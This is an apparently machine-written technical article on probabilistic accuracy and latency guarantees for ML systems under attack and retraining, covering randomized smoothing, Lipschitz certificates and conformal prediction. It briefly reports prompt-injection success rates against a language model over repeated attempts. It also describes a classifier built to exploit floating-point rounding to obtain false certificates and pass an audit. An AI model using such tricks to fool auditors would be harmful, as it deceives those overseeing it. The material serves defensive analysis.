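# Probabilistic guarantees on the accuracy and response time of machine-learning systems under attack and retraining

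## What a probabilistic guarantee promises, and against whom

A probabilistic guarantee for a machine-learning system is a proven statement that, under stated assumptions, a particular failure, such as a wrong label or a late answer, happens with at most a stated probability. Machine-learning systems rely on a model fitted to data rather than on rules written by a programmer. They recognise images, look up records in databases, detect pedestrians for cars and write text. Almost none of them is always correct, so people who depend on them need to know how often they may fail.

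Attackers and retraining both complicate a probabilistic guarantee. An adversary, meaning a person or program trying to make the system fail, may supply some of the inputs or training data, and the owner usually keeps updating the model after deployment. Statisticians, designers of randomised algorithms and engineers of real-time systems have each developed guarantees for part of this problem, but they use "99%" to mean the probability of quite different events.

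### Where the chance comes from

In the commonest reading of "99% accurate", a trained classifier $f$ stays fixed and the chance lies in the input:

$$\Pr_{(X,Y)\sim D}\big[f(X)\neq Y\big]\le 0.01$$

Here $D$ is the population that the inputs $X$ and their correct answers $Y$ come from. The formula describes an average over $D$ and does not specify which inputs make up the bad 1%.

Chance can also lie in the data that the owner used to set the system up. Many systems adjust a threshold on a calibration sample $S$, a batch of labelled examples kept out of training, and an unlucky sample gives a bad threshold. One can average over this bad luck together with the test input, or keep the two apart:

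$$\Pr_{S,\,(X,Y)}\big[f_S \text{ errs on } (X,Y)\big]\le 0.01$$

$$\Pr_{S}\Big[\Pr_{(X,Y)}\big[f_S \text{ errs on } (X,Y)\mid S\big]\le 0.01\Big]\ge 1-\delta$$

The $\delta$ in the lower formula is the confidence parameter, the probability that the procedure issues a false guarantee. An owner draws only one calibration sample and must rely on it, so *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) describes the averaged version as possibly unsatisfactory in practice.

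The gap between the two can be large. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the exact distribution of the success rate for a method that returns a set of candidate answers and errs when the set misses the true one. With 99 independent calibration examples and a 99% target, the method admits every candidate that fits the model at least as well as the worst-fitting calibration example. Its success rate averages 99% over all possible samples. For any one sample, though, the rate behaves like the largest of 99 random numbers between 0 and 1, so it falls below 98% in $0.98^{99}$, or about 13.5%, of samples. Under the same rule with 299 examples, the rate reaches 99% in all but $0.99^{299}$, or about 5%, of samples. Satisfying the lower formula at $\delta=0.05$ therefore takes 200 more examples.

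The system may also flip coins of its own, written $R$ below, and then the order of the quantifiers decides nearly everything:

$$\text{for every } x:\ \Pr_R\big[A(x,R)\text{ is wrong}\big]\le 0.01$$

$$\Pr_R\big[\text{for every } x,\ A(x,R)\text{ is right}\big]\ge 0.99$$

Suppose a program picks a random number from 00 to 99 when it is installed, then fails on every input that ends in those two digits. It satisfies the upper formula, because each input has a 1% chance of ending in the chosen digits, but violates the lower formula, because every installed copy is wrong on some inputs.

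### Errors on average and errors on demand

A marginal guarantee holds only on average over inputs drawn from some population, while a pointwise guarantee holds for the particular input at hand. If an image filter errs on 10,000 of a million ordinary pictures, its owner can truthfully advertise a 1% error rate. But if an attacker finds some of those 10,000 pictures and submits only those, the filter will be wrong every time. The advertised rate is still true because it describes the population of ordinary pictures, which the attacker isn't drawing from.

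Finding such a picture takes little effort. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, describes an attacker who submits ordinary test inputs until the model gets one wrong, then keeps resubmitting that input. With error rate $r$, the search takes $1/r$ attempts on average, or 100 attempts at a 1% error rate. Goodfellow's own example is a classifier with a 2% error rate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. An attacker with 10,000 submissions needs about 50 to find a mistake, and repeating it raises the error rate across all the submissions to 99.51%. Keeping the error rate under this attack to 5% would require an ordinary error rate of roughly one in 10,000.

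Randomising the answers gives limited protection. If the attacker finds an input for which a wrong class is the most probable output, repeating it produces an error more than half the time in the two-class case that sets Goodfellow's limit. Refusing to answer any input seen before stops plain repetition, but an attacker with a copy of the model can collect thousands of different mistakes in advance and use each once. Goodfellow makes the same criticism of classifiers with certificates, which are computed proofs that no attack within a stated limit can change a given prediction. Each certificate covers a single input, but the accuracy reported with it is again an average over starting inputs.

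When inputs vary continuously, data alone cannot supply a useful pointwise guarantee, meaning one that holds at every input. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any method that covers the true answer with probability $1-\alpha$ at every input, whatever the population, must include each possible answer, however absurd, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Their proof adds to the population a tiny chance of one input $x$ paired with an arbitrary answer $y$. The sample will almost certainly not contain $x$, so the method behaves as before, but the guarantee now requires it to cover $y$ at $x$. Since $y$ was arbitrary, the same requirement applies to every answer. Useful pointwise guarantees therefore need something besides data, such as a limit on what the attacker can change or randomness that the attacker cannot see. With a finite number of groups of inputs, calibrating separately for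 each group also works, but the guarantee then applies to the group as a whole rather than to each input in it.

### Repeated attempts and the union bound

If each of 100 independent attempts succeeds with probability 1%, at least one succeeds with probability

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.634.$$

So a defence that stops 99 attempts in 100 loses to a patient attacker about 63% of the time. When nothing is known about how the attempts depend on one another, the standard tool is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities,

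$$\Pr[E_1\cup\dots\cup E_k]\le \Pr[E_1]+\dots+\Pr[E_k].$$

For the 100 attempts, the union bound gives 100%, which is true but uninformative. At 0.01% per attempt it gives 1%, however the attempts depend on one another. Designers mostly use the bound this way, making each failure probability so small that the sum stays small.

The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) describe a randomised data structure that answers each of $2^d$ possible queries correctly with probability at least $1-1/n$. One built copy may still give $2^d/n$ wrong answers. Building a number of copies proportional to $d$ and taking a majority vote fixes this. The chance of a wrong vote on any one query shrinks exponentially in $d$, fast enough that the sum over all $2^d$ queries stays small, so with high probability the structure is right on every query at once. A variant that needs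 less computation per query consults one copy, picked at random when the query arrives. Even an adversary who knows every random choice made during construction cannot find a query that this variant often gets wrong, provided the later random choices stay hidden.

Real attempts are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a language model reads, succeeded against an older Anthropic model. One very strong attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and a hundred would have been 38% and 99%. This pattern would arise if some targets were easy to attack and others very hard, and it means that nobody can compute the hundred-attempt rate from the single-attempt rate.

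Evidence from a long run of failed attacks has a similar limit. Willison (2026), commenting on 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts, warned that they provide no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. If the 6,000 attempts were independent draws from one population of attacks, they would put that population's success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. That bound would not cover a more sophisticated attacker, whose attacks would come from a different population.

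### What the adversary touches, changes and sees

NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev's slides on the same taxonomy list capabilities that include control over the training set, the model or the source code, and access to queries. For a guarantee, the main distinction is between an adversary who alters inputs, one who inserts or changes training data (poisoning), and one who chooses the sequence of queries. The guarantee must set a budget for each, because little can be proved against an attacker who may replace the whole photograph or training set. A budget might allow a change of at most $\varepsilon$ to each pixel, at most $K$ altered training examples, or at most $Q$ queries.

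That budget depends partly on the attacker's circumstances. In one of Goodfellow's examples, an intruder wears patterned glasses to fool face recognition at a guarded door, where a failed attempt may end in arrest. Someone testing fake images against an online detector can keep uploading candidates from anonymous accounts. The intruder can also test repeatedly without risking arrest by buying the recognition software and trying glasses at home.

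The timing of the adversary's choices matters as much as their number. A static adversary fixes all changes before the system runs. An adaptive adversary sees the system's earlier behaviour and chooses the next action accordingly. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, set this up as a game in which the adversary submits an update, the algorithm answers, and the adversary reads the answer before moving again. A robust algorithm must satisfy, for every strategy of the adversary,

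$$\Pr\big[\text{there is a round } t\le m \text{ with a wrong answer}\big]\le\delta.$$

The program with the secret two digits shows how adaptivity helps an attacker. A static attacker who commits to a single ending fails with probability 99%. An adaptive attacker tries the endings in turn, finds the bad one within 100 queries and uses it from then on. The analysis of a randomised algorithm assumes that its coins are independent of its input, and that assumption fails once the attacker can choose inputs using answers that leak information about the coins. The union bound remains valid, but the small per-query probabilities used in it were calculated for queries fixed in advance.

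Deterministic algorithms make no random choices that an attacker could learn, so Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues (2020) call them inherently robust in *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms*. This applies to algorithms proved correct on every input. A trained classifier is usually deterministic too, but it is correct only on average, so an adaptive attacker can still find its mistakes.

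Protection against adaptivity requires extra data or memory, but recent theoretical work has greatly reduced the amount. Suppose an analyst asks $k$ questions about averages in a population and wants every answer to be accurate within $\alpha$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, questions fixed in advance need $1/\alpha^2$ samples, while using a fresh sample for each adaptive question needs $k/\alpha^2$. For 10,000 questions at $\alpha=0.01$, these come to 10,000 and 100 million samples. An earlier method that adds noise to the answers needs $\sqrt{k}/\alpha^2$, which is a million samples in this example. Gribelyuk and colleagues proved that $\sqrt{k}/\alpha+1/\alpha^2$ samples are enough, or about 20,000 here, which is close to the known minimum.

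For data structures, Cherapanamjeri, Silwal and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Algorithms on Adaptive Inputs from Bounded Adversaries*, answer $Q$ adaptive queries with roughly $\sqrt{Q}$ copies instead of $Q$, combining the copies' answers with enough noise to hide each copy's random choices. Such savings are not always possible. *Separating Adaptive Streaming from Oblivious Streaming* (2021) presents a problem where the memory needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem size for static inputs, but as a power of the size itself for adaptive ones.

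### Response time as a random quantity

Promises about speed have the same ambiguities. Engineers describe the time $T$ that one request takes by its mean, by its tail latency (a high quantile, such as the time within which 99% of requests finish), by its deadline-miss rate, or by its worst-case execution time, an upper bound over all valid inputs and starting states of the hardware.

*A Survey of Probabilistic Timing Analysis Techniques for Real-Time Systems* (Davis and Cucu-Grosjean, 2019) gives an example of how these differ. An input selects one of four paths through a program, taking 10, 20, 30 or 40 units of time. The first three are equally common, and the fourth is taken only when a fault occurs, which happens in at most 1% of runs. The last column below adds an attacker who can trigger the fault at will.

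| Measure | Definition | Fault in 1% of runs | Attacker picks the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[T]$ | 20.2 | 40 |
| 99th percentile | smallest $t$ with $\Pr[T\le t]\ge 0.99$ | 30 | 40 |
| Miss rate, deadline 30 | $\Pr[T>30]$ | 1% | 100% |
| Worst-case execution time | $\max T$ | 40 | 40 |

Only the guarantee in the last row still holds against an attacker. A measured quantile depends on both the program and the workload used to measure it, and the attacker replaces the workload. Industrial practice sometimes adds a safety margin of 20% to the longest observed time, but Davis and Cucu-Grosjean point out that nothing guarantees that the result is an upper bound. They also describe an intermediate option, a curve that bounds the probability of exceeding each time budget in every valid scenario of operation. When engineers estimate the curve from measurements, it holds only for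 scenarios that the measurements represent.

Bounds for several jobs in a row need further assumptions. *Exploring Busy Period for Worst-Case Deadline Failure Probability Analysis* (2025) studies the worst-case probability that a task misses its deadline when jobs may arrive in different patterns, and it models execution times as independent. An attacker who sends ten slow inputs in a row violates this independence assumption.

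Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, recommend reporting the 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles of latency under both ordinary and hostile workloads. They reserve "worst case" for maxima that have been proved or exhaustively established, because most published attacks find slow inputs without showing that no other input is slower.

Even without an attacker, rare delays become common when one request depends on many servers. *The Tail at Scale*, an article on Google's web services, describes a hypothetical system in which each server is slow on 1% of requests. A user request that must wait for 100 servers is then slow 63% of the time. One remedy is to send a second copy of a late request to another server. In a Google benchmark, this cut the 99.9th-percentile response time from 1,800 to 74 milliseconds while adding 2% more requests. It works because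 the delay usually comes from interference on one machine rather than the request itself. An input designed to require heavy computation would be slow on both machines.

### When the model changes

Training on new data replaces $f$ with another function $f'$. The old guarantee still holds for $f$, but $f$ is no longer in use, and a certificate issued for it does not automatically apply to $f'$. Even if each version errs on 1% of inputs, they may err on different inputs and so disagree on as many as 2%. Response time can also change if the amount of computation depends on what the model has learned.

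The owner can test each new version, but each test adds its own chance $\delta$ of a false guarantee. With twenty independent tests at $\delta=0.05$, the probability of at least one false guarantee could reach 64%, unless the owner divides the allowed error probability among the tests or uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all valid at once. Goodfellow observed that one can vet a fixed model rigorously before deployment, but nobody could yet verify in advance that a training procedure would keep producing reliable updates. He nevertheless argued that deployed models must keep changing, because an attacker who has found a weak point in a fixed model can exploit it indefinitely. An update that removes a known weakness can therefore also invalidate the earlier evidence that the model is reliable.

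Any system with such a guarantee therefore raises three questions. What does the proof assume about the data, the hardware and the source of randomness? What can the adversary alter, how much of it, and what can they observe first? When the owner updates the model, does the guarantee still hold, need a new proof, or lapse?

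## An image classifier certified against small input changes

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy that looks identical to a person. An attacker who has the network can usually compute such a copy by changing many pixels slightly in well-chosen directions. Testing can't rule out mislabelled copies because there are far too many possible copies to try, and later attacks have broken many defences that were supported only by test results. A certificate proves that no copy within a stated distance of the photograph is mislabelled.

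Researchers usually measure the size of an input change by its $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a change of length 1 could alter one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25, or a thousand pixels by 8 on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

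### From noisy votes to a radius

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier $f$, the base classifier, into a new classifier $g$ that answers by majority vote. It adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs $f$ on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big]$$

The owner picks the noise level $\sigma$. For a neural network nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

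1. Run $f$ on a small batch of noisy copies and note the leading class.
2. Run $f$ on a fresh, much larger batch of $n$ copies, commonly 100,000, and count the votes $k$ for that class. The fresh batch matters because a class picked for its lead in the first batch may owe part of that lead to luck.
3. Compute a lower bound $\underline p$ on the true probability of that class. The Clopper-Pearson method takes the value at which $k$ or more votes out of $n$ would occur with probability exactly $\alpha$, usually 0.001.
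4. If $\underline p$ exceeds one half, return the class with the radius $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Otherwise abstain.

Suppose $\sigma=0.5$ and about 80,400 of 100,000 noisy copies of a dog picture are classified as "dog". The lower bound is then 0.80, and since $\Phi^{-1}(0.80)\approx0.84$, the radius is about 0.42. $g$ therefore still returns "dog" after any change to the picture shorter than 0.42.

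This pointwise guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The only randomness is in the noise that the sampler drew, and $\alpha$ bounds the probability that a single certificate is false. If 10,000 pictures are certified at $\alpha=0.001$, the expected number of false certificates is therefore at most ten.

The theorem places no conditions on the architecture of $f$, but each vote must be independent of the others. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) describes a classifier that violates this condition by returning 0 for its first million calls and 1 from then on. It receives certificates for an answer that it later stops giving. An owner who keeps training a network after deployment must therefore freeze one version for the whole vote.

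### Why the radius holds

We know from the vote only that $f$ answers "dog" on at least a share $\underline p$ of the noise cloud around $x$. To bound the harm a fixed change $\delta$ could do, we look among all classifiers that fit this fact for the one that gives "dog" the fewest votes in the cloud around $x+\delta$.

The worst classifier uses its "dog" answers on points that are common in the old cloud and rare in the new one. Both clouds are Gaussian with the same width, so the ratio of their densities depends only on how far a point lies along the direction of $\delta$. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$ and answers "dog" on the side facing away from the attack. This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best test for distinguishing two distributions.

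To hold a share $\underline p$ of the old cloud, the boundary must lie $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)$ beyond $x$. Seen from the new centre it is closer by $\|\delta\|$, so the worst possible vote for "dog" is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which exceeds one half exactly when $\|\delta\|<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)$. In the example, an attack of length 0.3 leaves "dog" with at least 60% of the vote, and an attack of length 0.42 may bring it down to 50%. Very near the edge, a sampled vote on the attacked picture may be too close to call, and the system then abstains.

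The flat-boundary classifier is consistent with the votes, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote count alone. Earlier analyses of smoothing gave smaller guaranteed radii from the same information.

### More samples, slightly larger radii

A unanimous vote does not give an unlimited radius. If all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, which stays below 1 for any finite $n$. At $\sigma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.001$:

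| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound $\underline p$ | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,950 | 0.9965 | 1.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 24 million | 0.9999997 | 2.50 |

Increasing the number of copies from 1,950 to 100,000 multiplies the computation by 51 and the maximum radius by 1.4. Raising $\sigma$ takes far less computation to increase the maximum radius, but heavier noise also hides what is in the picture. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their smoothed classifier got 67% of ordinary pictures right at $\sigma=0.25$, 57% at $\sigma=0.5$ and 44% at $\sigma=1$.

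The base classifier also has to label noisy pictures correctly, which ordinary training doesn't teach it to do. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) smoothed networks trained with and without noisy pictures, at $\sigma=0.5$. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed network correctly labelled and certified 63.4% of pictures at radius zero with noise training, and 8.4% without it. On ImageNet, the figures were 56.5% and 0.4%. So although the theorem covers any classifier, an owner who wants useful radii usually has to retrain.

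Certification is also slow. With 100,000 copies, Lin and colleagues needed 9.8 seconds per picture on CIFAR-10 and 123.5 seconds on ImageNet, using a data-centre graphics processor. A system that must respond within a fraction of a second can't run this check on each input.

### Certificates from a single pass

Another family of certificates uses a Lipschitz constant instead of sampling. A function has Lipschitz constant $K$ if moving its input by a distance $d$ never moves its output by more than $Kd$. Suppose a two-class network answers according to the sign of a score $s(x)$ with Lipschitz constant $K$. An attacker must move the score to zero to change the answer, so no input change smaller than $|s(x)|/K$ can succeed. With $K=1$ and a score of 0.6, the certified radius is 0.6. For more classes, one compares the top class with each rival and takes the smallest radius. Computing the certificate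 takes one run of the network, and the certificate cannot be false, apart from rounding error.

A tight $K$ is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound for the whole network, but small overestimates compound. If the bound is 10% too high at each of 32 layers, the product is 21 times too high and the certified radius 21 times too small. Designers therefore build layers whose constants they know exactly, mainly from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length.

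Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach to networks with one to two billion parameters. Earlier designs computed each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained numbers, which takes a lot of computation. LipNeXt updates the matrices by small rotations, which it approximates to reduce computation, and resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data. To mix information between neighbouring parts of a picture, it shifts some channels one position up, down, left or right. Hu and colleagues proved that, among convolutions that treat each channel separately and wrap around at the picture's edge, only such shifts (with or without a change of sign) preserve length.

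They trained one two-billion-parameter model for each of two radii. The table sets these beside the 2019 results for smoothing.

| ImageNet classifier | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 36/255 (about 0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
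| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |

LipNeXt improved on the best earlier Lipschitz network by about eight points at radius 1. It still trails the smoothing results of seven years earlier by about 15 points on both ordinary and certified accuracy. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, smoothing an ensemble of noise-trained networks reached 39.6% certified accuracy at radius 1. But Hu and colleagues note that smoothing requires so much computation that most evaluations have used samples of 1,000 pictures or fewer.

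Hu and colleagues also argue that a false-certificate rate of even 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate takes many more samples. When all votes agree, though, cutting $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a billion at the same radius takes only three times as many copies. The speed gap is the more serious handicap, and it also matters for updates, because a network retrained under the same orthogonality constraint still has $K=1$, and one pass gives each picture a new radius.

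### A faster method whose proof does not carry over

Lin and colleagues tried to bring smoothing close to single-pass speed. Their Laplace-Bridged Smoothing runs the network only once and measures how sensitive its internal features are to small input changes. From this it predicts how Gaussian noise would spread the final scores. It then replaces that spread with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over sets of class probabilities, and draws the 100,000 samples from it. Finally, it applies the usual lower bound and radius formula.

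This took 0.7 seconds per picture on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet, about one-fourteenth and one-eleventh as long as ordinary smoothing. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, the time for one small network fell from 690.9 seconds to 1.4, a 494-fold speedup.

Lin and colleagues describe the result as a formal guarantee, but the lower bound applies to the Dirichlet distribution, not to the network's actual votes. They prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the predicted spread when the scores vary little, but they do not reduce the certified radius to account for the remaining error. They predict the spread by treating the network as linear within the range of the noise. At $\sigma=0.5$ on CIFAR-10, a typical noise vector has length 28, so this range is far larger than the certified radii of around 1.

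In the paper's own results for CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, the new method certified 85.4% of pictures at radius zero, while actual votes certified 8.4%. For roughly three pictures in four, the method therefore certified a majority that real sampling did not confirm. Until someone bounds this gap, its radii are estimates that need checking against real sampling, like other proxies for a certificate that take little compute.

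### Carrying a certificate over to a changed network

When the owner replaces $f$ with a new network $f'$, recertifying a test set from scratch can take hours. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) shows how to reuse the votes from $f$ when the two networks rarely disagree.

Let $\zeta$ be an upper bound on the probability that $f$ and $f'$ give different labels to the same noisy copy of $x$. The new network can fail to say "dog" on a copy only if the old one failed to say it or the two disagree. By the union bound,

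$$\Pr[f'(x+\varepsilon)=\text{dog}]\ \ge\ \underline p-\zeta,$$

and the radius for the new smoothed classifier is at least $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline p-\zeta)$. The chances of error add up as well. If the owner allowed 0.001 for $\underline p$ and 0.001 for $\zeta$, the new certificate is false with probability at most 0.002. In the running example, with $\sigma=0.5$ and $\underline p=0.80$:

| Disagreement bound $\zeta$ | $\underline p-\zeta$ | Radius for the new network |
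|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | no certificate |

To measure $\zeta$, the owner regenerates some of the original noise from saved random seeds, runs the new network on those copies, and counts how often its label differs from the stored one. This saves work because the probability of a rare event takes fewer samples to estimate to within a given margin. Ugare and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability to within half a percentage point at 99% confidence takes 41,500 samples if the true value is 5%, but 216,900 if it is 50%.

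They tested two common ways of shrinking a finished network. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits, and pruning deletes the smallest weights. With 1,000 noisy copies per picture, the average $\zeta$ for quantization was between 0.006 and 0.01. The lower figure is about the smallest possible with 1,000 copies, since the bound would be near 0.007 even if the networks never disagreed. Pruning 5% or 10% of the weights gave values up to 0.02, and pruning 20% gave values up to 0.09. A $\zeta$ of 0.09 would cut the example's radius from 0.42 to 0.28.

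In the main experiment on CIFAR-10, certifying 500 pictures for a quantized network took 0.71 hours instead of 2.91, a speedup of 4.1 times for the same average radius. On ImageNet the comparable speedup was 1.2 to 1.3 times. The speedup depended heavily on the noise level. For a smaller CIFAR-10 network whose original certificates used a million copies per picture, one form of quantization gave an average speedup of 5.85 times at $\sigma=1$ but only 1.15 times at $\sigma=0.25$. For an ImageNet network with 20% of its weights pruned, the method was sometimes slower than certifying the network from scratch.

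Subtracting $\zeta$ reduces the radius most when the old vote was nearly unanimous. Lowering $\underline p$ from 0.999 to 0.993 shrinks the radius from 1.55 to 1.23, while the same subtraction at 0.80 shrinks it by only about 0.01. Ugare and colleagues therefore use fresh votes from the new network when $\underline p$ is above a threshold of about 0.99.

After full retraining, however, $\zeta$ can be large. Suppose the old and new networks each call 80% of the noisy copies "dog", but fail on different copies. They then disagree on 40%, and the subtraction leaves 0.40, too little for any certificate. A fresh vote would have given the new network the same radius as the old one, 0.42. The method counts every disagreement as a lost vote, even when the new network corrects a mistake. It remains sound because the owner measures $\zeta$ on the new network, but it may return no certificate, in which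 case the owner needs to run a full vote.

Even a mild-looking change can have this effect. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (Nirala, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. Rewording the descriptions creates a new classifier. Wordings that CLIP represented as nearly identical mostly differed by more than one percentage point in the top class's probability. When Nirala and colleagues searched 70 known wordings for the best match to each picture, only about 30% of pictures had one with disagreement below 1%. The rest needed full certification. On ImageNet with one version of CLIP, the overall speedup fell from 1.68 times at low noise to 0.94 times, a slight slowdown, at high noise.

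Nirala and colleagues saved much more time by reusing the output of CLIP's image-processing part, which rewording the descriptions doesn't change. They stored this output for all 100,000 noisy copies of a picture and compared it with the new descriptions. This gave the same certificate as a full vote in 1.44 seconds instead of 67, but required hundreds of megabytes of storage per picture. When they replaced the stored outputs with a fitted Gaussian distribution to save space, the radius was sometimes too large, so they labelled that version a heuristic. Retraining the image-processing part would make the stored outputs useless.

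Both shortcuts need the saved old votes or outputs for the same picture. An owner can use the shortcuts to check whether a test set's certificates still hold after an update, but a new picture needs a full vote. Because $\zeta$ describes noisy copies of one picture, it doesn't measure how often two versions of the classifier disagree on live traffic.

### Stable answers can be wrong

A certificate's radius measures the distance to the nearest picture with a different label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that papers commonly describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. That description is correct only if the picture at the centre is clean and correctly labelled, which a researcher with an answer key can check but the operator of a live system can't. If an attacker has already altered a picture of a dog so that the system labels it "cat", and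 the "cat" vote is strong enough, the system will certify "cat", and the radius may be the distance back to "dog".

Their extreme case is a useless classifier that ignores its input and gives one fixed label with probability 0.75, yet certifies every picture with a radius of 0.34 at $\sigma=0.5$. Cullen and colleagues point out that no theorem supports using small radii to detect attacked pictures, although such pictures might tend to have smaller radii because they lie near a decision boundary. They add that an attacker can use published radii to rule out places to search, and recommend showing the radii only to people with trusted access.

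The objection is right about what a certificate says on its own. A good deal more follows if the operator knows that no attack exceeds some length $\varepsilon$. Suppose the attacker changed a clean picture $x$ into $x'$, and the system certifies its label for $x'$ with a radius larger than $\varepsilon$. The clean picture then lies inside the certified ball around $x'$, so

$$\|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon<R(x')\quad\Longrightarrow\quad g(x)=g(x').$$

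The operator never sees $x$ but knows that the attack didn't change the answer. If the certified label is wrong, the system would have got the clean picture wrong too. So the certified "cat" in the example must either have a radius of at most $\varepsilon$ or come from a dog picture that the classifier would have mistaken for a cat without the attack. Cullen and colleagues accept that a bounded attacker can't change a certified prediction, but stress that it may still be incorrect.

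Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. If it is 49% at radius 0.5, the classifier still labels at least 49% of pictures correctly under any attack shorter than 0.5. This assumes that the starting pictures come from the same population as the test set. An attacker who can choose the starting picture will pick one from the other 51%, a weakness Goodfellow identified in all such averages.

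The guarantee covers only changes within $\varepsilon$, and the certificate doesn't keep attackers within that limit. Someone who uploads a file can change every pixel as much as they like. Cullen and colleagues fear that the word "guarantee" will lead owners to drop other precautions. They answer the objection that partial protection is still better than none by arguing that a false sense of security could cancel the benefit. Their argument doesn't show how users react to certificates, which is an empirical question, but an owner can avoid the confusion by stating $\varepsilon$ and the reason for believing that attackers will stay within it.

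### Changes outside the ball

The certificate limits the overall length of a change, so tiny changes to many values can together exceed it. A full-colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Moving every value by one step on the 0-to-255 scale, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record, produces a change of length 1.52, which a certificate of radius 1 doesn't cover. CIFAR-10 pictures have only 3,072 values, so the running example's radius of 0.42 covers a one-step change to every value, but not a two-step change.

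Rotating or shifting a picture slightly can also change many pixel values by a lot while leaving its content easy to recognize. Cullen and colleagues note that certificates for pixel changes are unlikely to cover such attacks. Researchers have adapted smoothing to rotations, shifts and altered patches, but each version covers only the kind of change it was built for.

### Rounding errors

The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that exploits this rounding. Given a number $x$, it subtracts a constant $a=210/255$, adds it back, and answers 1 if the result equals $x$ exactly. Noisy copies of $a$ nearly always pass this check, because rounding has already removed the digits that would be lost. Noisy copies of 0 pass only 46% of the time. With $\sigma=0.5$ and 100,000 samples, a simple lower bound certifies a radius of 1.26 around $a$,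 and the tighter Clopper-Pearson bound certifies 1.9. Both radii include 0, which is 0.82 from $a$, but the smoothed classifier gives a different answer there.

The proof of smoothing relies on overlap between the noisy versions of neighbouring pictures. Voráček and Hein found that with rounding and thousands of pixels, the two sets of noisy versions can have almost nothing in common, so a classifier can identify which picture the noise was added to. They used this to build a two-class CIFAR-10 classifier that received certificates of radius 3 on all of 1,000 test pictures, even though each had an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest vendor who knew the test pictures could use such a classifier to pass an audit. For the ordinary networks they tested, their corrected procedure gave nearly the same certificates as the usual one. It takes almost no extra computation for images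 with whole-number pixel levels, and needs only a source of fair coin flips.

Rounding can also break certificates on classifiers that were not designed to exploit it. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched systematically for rounding errors that push a certified input across the boundary. They found them in linear classifiers, whose radius is mathematically exact, and in neural networks with conservative certificates. They propose interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through every calculation so that the final radius allows for rounding. For Lipschitz networks, Voráček and Hein expect the errors to be very small, because such networks barely amplify them, and the owner can track them during the same pass that computes the certificate.

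## Prediction sets that are right on average

Even a certified label can be wrong. Conformal prediction directly limits how often the answer is wrong. It returns a set of labels instead of one, and the set contains the true label with a probability the owner chooses, such as 90%. This works for any classifier, though a poor one needs larger sets. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that the 90% is an average over both inputs and calibration samples.

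### The rank argument

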